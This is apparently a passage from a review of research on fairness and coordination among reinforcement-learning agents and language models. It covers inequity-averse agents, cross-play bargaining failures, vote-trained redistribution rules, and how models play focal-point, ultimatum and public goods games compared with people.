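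Most of the evidence comes from people dealing with other people, and Clifton lists several reasons why it may not carry over to machines. It was unclear when people would believe a machine's threat or promise. People also tend to assume others think fewer steps ahead than they do, but may not assume this of a computer they think is highly intelligent. Laboratory stakes are small, whereas Clifton's agenda is mainly about catastrophes. Attitudes may also change as people get used to intelligent machines, so even a good experiment's results could become outdated.

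### Inequality as a training signal

Designers can also use behavioural research to decide what an agent should aim for. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) did this with Fehr and Schmidt's formula, in which a player loses utility both by having less than others and by having more. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually learns to repeat those that bring more reward.

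Five agents at a time moved around a grid in one of two games. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, but waste in a distant reservoir slows the growth of apples, and cleaning it up earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Agents can fine each other in both games. Agents whose training rewarded only the apples they picked themselves did badly in both.

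Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, but in these games agents earn rewards at different moments. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards count for less. If rₜ is an agent's reward at step t, its running total is

eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + rₜ,

where γλ is a number below 1. If it is 0.9, an apple picked ten steps ago counts for about a third of an apple. At every step, the agent loses reward in proportion to how far its total is behind the others' totals, ahead of them, or both.

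The penalty for being ahead worked well in Cleanup, provided enough agents had it, because it made picking apples less rewarding while others cleaned. The penalty for being behind did not help in Cleanup, but it worked well in Harvest even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others for picking too much. Hughes and colleagues think timing explains much of the benefit. The damage from overpicking appears long after the act, so a learning agent has trouble connecting the two, while the penalty for inequality arrives almost at once.

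The agents did best with a weight of 5 on being behind and 0.05 on being ahead, whereas the average estimates for people are 0.467 and 0.331. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the agents compared running totals instead of single payoffs, but the formula was evidently more useful for training agents than for describing human players.

### Agents that have never met

In both games the agents had the same abilities and opportunities, so equal treatment was an obvious goal. At two workshops of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, Stastny and colleagues objected that most research on cooperative agents had used games like these, with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can agree on. They considered a harder case, in which two companies, each with its own idea of fairness, separately train agents to negotiate for them, and the agents meet only after training.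 Their agents were lookup tables and small neural networks that learned one game from scratch.

In self-play, an agent plays the partner it trained with, while in cross-play it plays an agent from a separate training run. An agent can do very well in self-play by relying on a convention that agents from other training runs don't share.

Their simplest bargaining problem is an asymmetric battle of the sexes, which the agents play repeatedly.

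| | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian function selects B for both agents, which gives a total reward of 5. Stastny and colleagues trained the other agents on the total reward minus a penalty for the gap between the two agents' recent rewards, instead of on the egalitarian function. If the penalty is β per unit of difference, this function's value in a single round is 5 − 3β for B and 4 for S, so it selects S if β is above one third.

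If agent 1 follows the utilitarian rule and agent 2 follows the inequality-averse one, they choose B and S and earn nothing. They also earn nothing if they swap rules, even though each then follows the rule that favours the other agent. Such agents can fail to coordinate without being selfish, like the people who conceded too readily in the $5.10 coordination game.

The other new game is a version of the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. In the original, an agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Both do best if each takes only coins of its own colour, so there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In the asymmetric version, two kinds of coin appear together. The agents can collect a cooperation coin only by moving onto it at the same time, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the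 agent of the matching colour can collect a disagreement coin. The agents' total payoff is largest if they always take cooperation coins. An inequality-averse rule lets the agent that gains less from those coins sometimes take a disagreement coin as compensation.

Comparing results across games requires a score that doesn't assume one fairness rule is correct. For each welfare function w used in a game, Stastny and colleagues calculated

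(w(outcome) − w(disagreement)) / (best possible w − w(disagreement))

and took the highest result. In the battle of the sexes, (4, 1) scores 1 because it is the best outcome under the utilitarian function, and (2, 2) scores 1 because it is the best under the inequality-averse one. Failing to match scores 0. The score therefore rewards any agreement that one of the rules can justify, but it ignores who had to give way.

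In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, agents did slightly worse in cross-play if they had trained on the same welfare function, and much worse if they had trained on different ones.

Agents can also acquire incompatible conventions without being given any fairness rule. Some of the agents used LOLA, a method in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, every training run produced agents that cooperated with those from other runs. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, some runs settled on option B and others on option S, and agents from different runs often failed to choose the same option. Human groups similarly keep whatever convention their early rounds happened to produce, but people can usually see that a newcomer is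 following a different one.

### Fairness mistaken for cheating

The remaining agents used a form of tit-for-tat that Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in 2017. Before play, the designer trains a punishment policy and a pair of cooperative policies that maximise a welfare function. During play, the agent checks how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. If the gain is too large, the agent punishes the partner for a time and then cooperates again. Lerer and Peysakhovich always used the utilitarian function. Stastny and colleagues allowed any welfare function, and made punishment harsher by training the punishment policy to minimise the partner's reward.

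Punishing departures from cooperation works well in the prisoner's dilemma, because a partner that departs from it is almost certainly exploiting the agent. In the asymmetric Coin Game, however, an inequality-averse agent may take a disagreement coin as compensation. A utilitarian partner has learned that both should always go for the cooperation coins, so it treats this as defection and punishes it. People could misunderstand each other in the same way in an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma, and this can start feuds in groups that disagree about fair contributions.

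The battle of the sexes shows a different weakness. An agent that chooses S while its partner chooses B gains nothing, so the partner doesn't register a defection or punish it. Neither agent has a way to respond to the mismatch, so they can keep choosing B and S indefinitely.

The table gives the cross-play scores in the asymmetric Coin Game. Stastny and colleagues proposed flexible agents, which hold both rules, as the remedy.

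| | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent inequality-averse | Second agent flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Giving the two agents different rules was disastrous in only one of the two possible assignments. A likely explanation is that the first agent gains more from the cooperation coins. If it is utilitarian, it punishes the second agent for taking compensation. If the first agent would allow compensation but the second never takes any, both keep collecting cooperation coins and neither has anything to punish. Whether two fairness rules clash may depend on which side holds which rule. Designers working for different clients would tend to produce the bad combination, because each would choose the rule that favours their own client.

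### Checking for another rule before punishing

Stastny and colleagues call an agent norm-adaptive if it can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Their agent starts with a set of acceptable welfare functions and follows one of them, chosen at random or in order of preference. If its partner departs from the expected behaviour, the agent checks whether the partner is following another welfare function. If so, it draws again from its own set and follows that function. It punishes the partner only for a real defection.

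The checks must run in this order, because an agent that tested for defection first would still punish compensation. People in the Utrecht public goods experiment were similarly tolerant of contributions that some reasonable rule could justify.

In the battle of the sexes, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common. If both agents draw from the same two rules with equal probability, they match half the time. If they redraw after each mismatch, only about 3% of pairs are still mismatched after five draws. In the Coin Game, making just one agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

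Drawing a function with equal probability is inefficient if the set is large. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the functions that the partner is likely to be using. For agents that deal with people, experiments could supply these weights. One possible source is the Japanese students' choices among rules for dividing the return on a joint project. These weights would be only a rough guide, because many students abandoned their rule once it cost them money.

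The evidence for the remedy is narrow. It comes from two small games, and the designers wrote the list of rules and the switching procedure by hand. Each agent also knew exactly what every outcome was worth to the other, which a company would rarely reveal in a negotiation. Stastny and colleagues discarded some training runs, including runs of the battle of the sexes in which agents trained on the utilitarian function had learned the equal outcome. Removing these runs allows a clean test of what happens when rules clash, but the results don't give a realistic estimate of how often they would.

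### What flexibility costs

A flexible agent avoids deadlock by being willing to give way, which its partner can exploit. If agent 2 follows only the inequality-averse rule and agent 1 accepts both rules, agent 1 keeps redrawing until it draws the inequality-averse one. The pair then earns a perfect score of (2, 2) in the battle of the sexes, although only agent 1 has given way.

Designers therefore face a bargaining problem of their own when they choose how flexible to make their agents. The next table shows this choice using the payoffs from the battle of the sexes. Two flexible agents settle on each rule half the time, so their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5, ignoring the rounds they lose before they match.

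| | Agent 2 is flexible | Agent 2 insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Agent 1 insists on the largest total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each designer does better with a rigid agent if the other designer's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if it is rigid. Stastny and colleagues argue that designers have an incentive to include more than their favourite rule, because adding rules makes neither side worse off. This is true when the partner is rigid, but against a flexible partner, agent 1 earns 4 by insisting on its favourite rule and only 3 by being flexible.

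The table has the structure of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Clifton warns that such games can produce a race to commit, like drivers hurrying to be the first to throw out the steering wheel. A company that announced early that its agent accepts only one rule would pressure the others to be flexible. If both companies did this at once, their agents would be stuck. In the equilibrium in which neither designer knows what the other will do, each builds a rigid agent with probability one third, so one pair in nine ends in deadlock.

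Intermediate designs face the same trade-off. If each agent draws its own favourite rule nine times out of ten, it concedes less often, but the two agents match on only 18% of draws, and 37% of pairs still have not matched after five draws.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no cleverer procedure can fully avoid this. Suppose agent 1 is built for the utilitarian convention, which gives agent 2 a payoff of 1 per round. If agent 2 could get more than 1 from the same agent by insisting on equality, the convention would no longer be an equilibrium. An agent 1 that cannot be exploited must therefore hold a partner that insists on equality to 1 or less. Likewise, an agent 2 built for the equal convention must hold an agent 1 that insists on the utilitarian one to 2 or less.

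When two such agents meet, they can earn at most 2 and 1. They could reach this, for example, by following each rule in a third of the rounds and failing to match in the rest. Communication doesn't remove this limit, because the limit comes from what each agent has to do to make insisting unprofitable. Agents without a careful way of handling disagreement can do much worse. If each permanently punishes any departure from its own convention, both can end up with nothing.

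Despite this result, a designer may reasonably choose a flexible agent and accept some exploitation to avoid deadlock, especially if deadlock is very damaging or most partners are flexible too. People who reject low ultimatum offers make the opposite trade, giving up money to be harder to exploit. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might discuss the principles behind the rules before choosing one. But if any good argument could persuade an agent, a partner that only pretended to be open to persuasion could exploit it.

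### A redistribution rule that people voted for

Separately trained agents have no common authority to choose a rule for them. A group that has one can avoid this problem if its members accept the authority's rule, so designers have looked for rules that people would choose. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to design a rule for sharing the returns from a public goods game, with the aim of winning votes.

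One reason to use votes is that a formula chosen by researchers can lead to strange results. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describe an earlier project, the AI Economist, which trained a system to set taxes in a simulated economy so as to maximise the product of total income and equality. The system set marginal tax rates above 50% at all income levels, with rates of up to 80% for people on lower incomes, which few voters would be likely to accept.

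In Koster and colleagues' game, one player in a group of four had 10 coins a round, and the other three had equal amounts of 2 to 10 coins each. The experimenters multiplied all contributions by 1.6, as in the standard game, but the fund did not have to be divided equally. They compared the learned rule with three rules familiar to political philosophers. The table shows what the rich player and each of the others receive under each rule when the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4.

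| Rule | What a player's payout depends on | Everyone contributes everything | The rich player contributes only 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | nothing, because all payouts are equal | 8.8 and 8.8 | 6.8 and 6.8 |
| Libertarian | the player's own contribution | 16 and 6.4 | 8 and 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | the share of the endowment contributed | 8.8 and 8.8 | 3.9 and 7.8 |

Under the libertarian rule, every player gets back 1.6 times what they put in, so everyone gains by contributing, but inequality persists. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards poorer players for giving a large share of a small endowment, but a rich player who contributes all 10 coins gets back only 8.8 and would do better to keep them. In a first experiment with 756 people, poorer players learned to contribute more under this rule, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the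 others were poorer.

To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games. In pilot games, the best predictor of a player's vote was the payout relative to the endowment, so the simulated players voted on that basis. Another network then tried redistribution rules on the simulated players and learned which won the most votes. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, used the new data to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

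The learned rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their endowment. This punished free riders, as people do in public goods games, without anyone having to decide whom to punish or risk retaliation.

Each group in the main test played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money. Each rule's chance of being chosen equaled its share of the votes, so players had no reason to vote against their real preference.

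| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Rule trained on selfish simulated players | 57.2% of 736 |
| Human referees | 62.4% of 244 |

The fourth rival provides the most direct evidence that behavioural data are useful. It was trained by the same method, but with simulated players who maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. When wealth was unequal, the resulting rule paid mainly the three poorer players and neglected the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too. When endowments were equal, the two rules performed almost identically, and the rule trained on imitations of people received 47.9% of the votes. Human data mattered when endowments were unequal, as the bargaining experiments would lead us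 to expect.

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They responded less to what players contributed and were less willing to give the rich player a low payout. They also gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

The learned rule's win over the liberal egalitarian rule is less impressive than it looks, because its share of the votes fell as endowments became more unequal. It received 64.5% with equal endowments, but the liberal egalitarian rule is then identical to the libertarian one, and players have no conflict over how to treat different endowments. Its share was 54.5% with moderate inequality. Under the most unequal endowments, where people had the most reason to disagree about fairness, it received 47.4%, which was not significantly different from half, so it was about as popular as a rule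 philosophers already had.

A majority vote also gives the three poorer players more influence than the rich one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities. The rich player in this game could resist by not contributing, which limited how much a popular rule could disadvantage them, but minorities often have no such power. It is also unclear how well the votes measured ideas of fairness, because payouts predicted votes best and many players may simply have preferred the rule under which they earned more.

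The players learned each rule by experience and did not know whether a person or a machine had designed it. People might vote differently if they read a description of the rule, or reject it if they knew a machine had designed it. Koster and colleagues made their rule easier to explain by giving the network no memory, so it could respond only to contributions in the current round. They presented the method as a way to develop proposals and said explicitly that they were not arguing for letting AI systems govern.

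### Later versions and strategic voters

Tacchetti and colleagues review several ways researchers had extended this work by 2025. One method, HCMD-zero, works without rival rules designed by researchers. People first vote between two games played under a random rule, and a network learns from their votes which features to strengthen. New people then vote on the improved rule. After about seven cycles, this produced a rule more popular than strong alternatives designed by people.

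Gradual training addresses a circular problem. To learn a good rule, the network needs an accurate model of how people will respond to it, but people can't respond to a rule that doesn't exist yet. Another method uses two nested loops. Simulated players adapt quickly to the current rule in the inner loop, and the rule changes slowly in the outer loop, after many groups have adapted to it. In simulations, this method led players to stable, desirable outcomes in games including the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. A rule trained this way for the public goods game also worked with new groups of people playing for money.

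None of these methods guarantees protection against strategic players. Someone who knows that their choices will train the next rule could act more resentful than they are, for example by withholding contributions until the rule pays them more. Flexible agents face a similar trade-off, because a designer that adapts to people's demands gives them a reason to exaggerate. In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues considered the research still largely a proof of concept. They also point out that voting on finished rules leaves out democratic deliberation, in which people might change one another's minds. They hope that systems able to discuss proposals in ordinary language will help provide that deliberation.

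## Language models in the same games

Agents that learn one game from scratch often fail with partners from a different training run. Large language models might do better with unfamiliar partners, because developers train them on human writing, which reflects much of what people find obvious or fair. Researchers can also test these models much as they test people, by describing a game in words and recording the answer.

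### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the coordination questions that Bardsley and others had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city's set has 14 questions, each with a short list of options such as days of the week or colours. Under the "pick" instruction, the model chooses an option. Under "guess", it tries to name the option its partner will choose, and under "coordinate", both partners earn points only if they choose the same one. The researchers ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders.

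Their score is the expected coordination rate multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and full agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The main results cover Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 (70B), Qwen 2 and 2.5 (72B), and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. The figures ending in "B" are model sizes in billions of parameters. The table shows average scores for people and for two of these families, with and without a prompt about local culture.

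| | People | Llama | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

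The models had their largest lead under "pick", where nobody was trying to match, so that lead is weak evidence of skill at coordination. People pick according to their different tastes, while repeated runs of closely related models tend to produce the same answer. The rise in agreement from "pick" to "coordinate" is a better measure of focal-point reasoning. People's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. Without the culture prompt, the Llama models' scores rose by 0.22 and 0.29, and the Qwen models' by 0.15 in both cities.

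It is unclear whether people or models did better in Nottingham, because Aharon and colleagues' text conflicts with their averages. They write that people clearly outperformed the models there when guessing or coordinating, even when the models came from one family. But their averages put the Llama models ahead of people and the Qwen models about level with them. Their main comparison pools models from different families, which lowers agreement, but this doesn't explain the conflict over single families.

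### Saturday night, Florida and a prime number

The models' mistakes are clearer in the individual questions. When people in Nottingham had to match on one of five times of the week, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. From a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida by a wide margin. The models tended to choose whichever came first, which doesn't help them match a partner who sees the list in another order. When the options were five prizes, people chose "win money" and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose "win chocolate" and scored 2.71.

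Another question listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who were guessing mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. Few people would notice this or expect a partner to notice it.

The GPT-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings, which affect how much they write before answering. Higher settings did not consistently improve coordination scores and sometimes lowered them. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate analysis and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Reasoning can find the best reply to an expected choice, but it cannot by itself establish what a partner will find conspicuous. It can also produce reasons that the partner would never think of. For example, given a prompt about Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B at the high setting often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football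 league that year.

The Nottingham prompt was one of three the researchers tried as a remedy. It raised the models' score on the days question to 4.74, with nearly every answer being Saturday night, but it didn't help on the Florida question. Another prompt, which recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, led the models to choose Ontario, the only Canadian province in the list. They then scored 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88, but people had mainly chosen Florida, so a model that chose Ontario would still usually have failed to match a person.

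The culture prompt also changed the description of the partner, not just the cultural cue. The basic prompt described the partner as another language model, while the Nottingham version described a person from Nottingham, so some of the improvement may come from specifying whom the model had to match. But the culture prompt also raised agreement under "pick", where there was no partner, so much of its effect may have been to make the answers more uniform.

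Aharon and colleagues combined people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B to see how well people and models would match each other. Under the basic "coordinate" instruction, this lowered the score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and by 0.87 in Nottingham, where it fell from 2.18 to about 1.31. If half of the combined answers came from people, a quarter of the pairs would contain two people's answers, a quarter two model answers, and half one of each. If the model's answers also matched each other at least as often as chance, the Nottingham score for mixed pairs would be at most about 1.03, meaning that a person and the model matched about as often as two people choosing at random, or less often. The culture prompt reduced the loss in Nottingham to 0.49.

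### Assigning discs on a shared board

Aharon and colleagues also tested models on a version of the bargaining table. In the economists' version, players claimed discs and earned nothing if they both claimed the same one. Here, each player assigns every disc to themselves or to the other player. If they agree about a disc, the player they named gets its value, but if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. Two players who each assign a disc to the other have disagreed, so they lose as much as two who each claim it.

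In one game, the blue player's square was on the left of the board and the other player's was on the right. Two discs worth 3 each lay closer to blue, and discs worth 3, 1 and 2 lay closer to the other player. If both players assigned each disc to the nearer player, each would get 6. But any assignment they agree on is an equilibrium, so with five discs there are 32.

A selfish player has a strong reason to claim a disc even when the other player probably wants it too. Suppose the other player will give up a disc worth v with probability p. Claiming it earns pv − 0.2(1 − p)v on average and giving it away earns −0.2pv, so claiming is better whenever p is above 1/7.

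The researchers paired GPT-oss-120B with choices that Mizrahi and colleagues had recorded from 93 university students in 2020. The table gives total payoffs over ten games when different players took the blue side against the students.

| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Students' payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other students | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
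| Program that assigns each disc to the closer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

Both the model and the students it played did better than students playing one another. Two programs that each claimed everything would lose 20.8 each, so the discs were worth 104 in total. Going by the sums in the table, students playing one another disagreed over about 36% of this value, while the model and the students disagreed over about 30%. But the simple nearness rule did better than the model, and its partners did better than the model's partners.

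The larger model earned about as much as the smaller one, but its partners earned much more. With the basic prompt, GPT-oss-20B earned 28.5 and its student partners earned 18.8. GPT-oss-120B also earned 28.5, but its partners earned 32.0. Telling GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff lowered its earnings slightly, to 27.3. A program that claimed everything for itself earned 37.5, so the model evidently did not carry out the selfish instruction very effectively.

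Recorded choices cannot show how people would respond to any of these players. The greedy program earned the most because the students had made their choices without knowing about it. Students who learned that their partner claimed everything would do best to claim no discs and avoid the penalties, while those who learned that their partner was accommodating could claim more. The comparison measures how well a model's assignments fit the habits of one group of students, not whether a person and a model would develop a common rule.

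### Battles of the sexes across models

Other experiments let models respond to a partner over several rounds. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the battle of the sexes, a match paid one player 10 and the other 7. Across six coordination games, the models coordinated in 62% to 85% of rounds, with little difference between developers. Affonso concludes that the models have largely converged on competent coordination.

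That conclusion is too broad for focal points. The six games include two versions of the battle of the sexes and a focal point game, but Affonso reports no separate rates for them. They also include matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to avoid a match. Affonso named the options with random letters, a sensible precaution that also removed the kind of label people might use to settle the conflict. Some partners were simple programs that always chose the same option, which made them easy to match. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had one trial in each condition and played only against programs, so the data cannot show how two of them would coordinate.

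Earlier experiments found large differences between models. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round of a repeated battle of the sexes, instead of taking turns as people typically do. A different prompt considerably improved its coordination. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the last round and GPT-4o reached a moderate level, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

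Exchanging messages does not always help models coordinate. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that models coordinated less with messages than without them in a repeated battle of the sexes, but cooperated more with messages in the prisoner's dilemma. The results also differed substantially between Arabic, English and Vietnamese. By contrast, people in the bargaining table game almost always agreed when the conflict of interest was mildest and they could see each other's claims.

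### Offers, demands and negotiation

Many models make ultimatum offers in the human range. Affonso reports that the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models offered 40% to 50% of the sum, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. In the Nash demand game, the Claude models asked for 32% to 41% on average. Two players making such demands would leave 18% to 36% of the money unclaimed, whereas almost all of Schelling's respondents chose the equal split.

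Language models that make generous offers may still accept unfair ones. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models with human data. In the dictator game, the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people did. In the ultimatum game, all the models except DeepSeek would accept lower offers than people would. If people reject low offers to enforce a fairness norm, most of these models did less to enforce it.

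*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and statistical programs in a bargaining game under identical conditions. The statistical programs pursued the largest gain and rejected many offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Total gains could look similar despite these differences, so a developer who checked only the total would not see how an agent had treated its partner.

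Training could also push models away from equal division. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) studies a buyer and a seller who each have a secret price limit, and counts a larger share of the gains from trade as better strategy. Training a model only to raise that share would reward it for taking more than half whenever it could.

### Contributing and punishing

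Models differ much more in public goods games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Agents had another 20 tokens for sanctions. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from its target. Without punishment, each agent would earn 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything.

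The table shows averages for some of the models. The human figures come from the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and others on which the design was based.

| Player | Contribution | Earnings per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | not given | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |
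| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperate less than conventional ones. The averages for the models they tested support this, but the models also differ in other aspects of their training. When o3-mini was run at a higher reasoning setting, contributions were larger and earnings were lower. Average contributions of 12.6 tokens should have raised earnings to about 47.5, so sanctions must have reduced each agent's earnings by more than 10 tokens a round. Heavy punishment also used up much of the gain from cooperation in human groups. Conventional models sustained cooperation mostly through rewards, whereas people relied more on punishment.

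Affonso found an even wider range of cooperation rates in ten games that included prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, from 1.5% of rounds for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These averages are not strictly comparable, because GPT-5 Nano also faced other language models while Opus faced only programs. But after a partner had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time and Opus 92.8%, so different partners cannot explain most of the gap.

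Cooperation also changed between generations. It fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A result for one model is therefore a poor guide to its successor. Models with similar average cooperation rates can also use different strategies. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth and last, when its partner could no longer retaliate, while Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds.

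Few experiments give the models unequal means, the situation in which people disagree most about fairness. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes one in which agents had $20, $50 and $80. It tested whether, as in human groups, only the richest members would give less when endowments differed. It had only ten unequal groups, each playing once, which is too few to detect small differences. The experiment was also meant to simulate people, so even a perfect match would not show which fairness rule a model would defend when acting for a rich or a poor client.

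### Can these choices count as preferences?

A person who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up money they could have spent, but a language model loses nothing by rejecting the same offer, because its payoffs are only numbers in its instructions. Even people give away more as dictators when the money is imaginary. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fits Fehr and Schmidt's formula to models' answers. This can summarise which offers a model rejects, but the estimated envy parameter is not evidence that the model feels envy.

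The models' training data probably also includes research on these games. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that prompts inducing sadness or disgust made most of its models reject more ultimatum offers, as such moods do in people. The paper acknowledges that the game and these effects are probably well represented in the training data, so the models may be repeating a published result. Memorisation explains successes better than failures. The Nottingham results appeared in 2010, and a model that had simply memorised them should have chosen Florida. Training on the literature also does not determine a model's answer, because the literature contains both the proof that selfish players defect and the evidence that people often cooperate.

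Small changes in wording are a more serious problem for attributing a stable preference to a model. The order of a list, the language of the instructions and the description of the partner all changed or may have changed the results above. People respond to wording too, as they did in the dictator games with taking. But a human sample contains many people with different histories, while a hundred runs of one model with one prompt mainly measure how variable its output is. More runs make the average more precise but don't show whether it would hold under a different prompt. Affonso planned tests with other cover stories and goals but did not run them on a large scale.

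A buyer of a negotiating agent needs to know what it will do, whether or not it has preferences. That is a good reason to run these experiments, provided they resemble the agent's actual work. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) argues that similar behaviour in people and machines does not establish similar reasoning. Two agents may both offer half, one because it expects a lower offer to be refused and the other because it has learned that half is the usual answer. They could behave quite differently once the responder loses the power to refuse.

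People may judge an agent's choices by different standards from those they use for one another. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) found that people considered low dictator gifts less acceptable from a language model than from a person. They also considered high ultimatum offers less acceptable from a model, but did not consider its rejections less appropriate than a person's. An agent that copied human offers could therefore seem unfair to its human partners.
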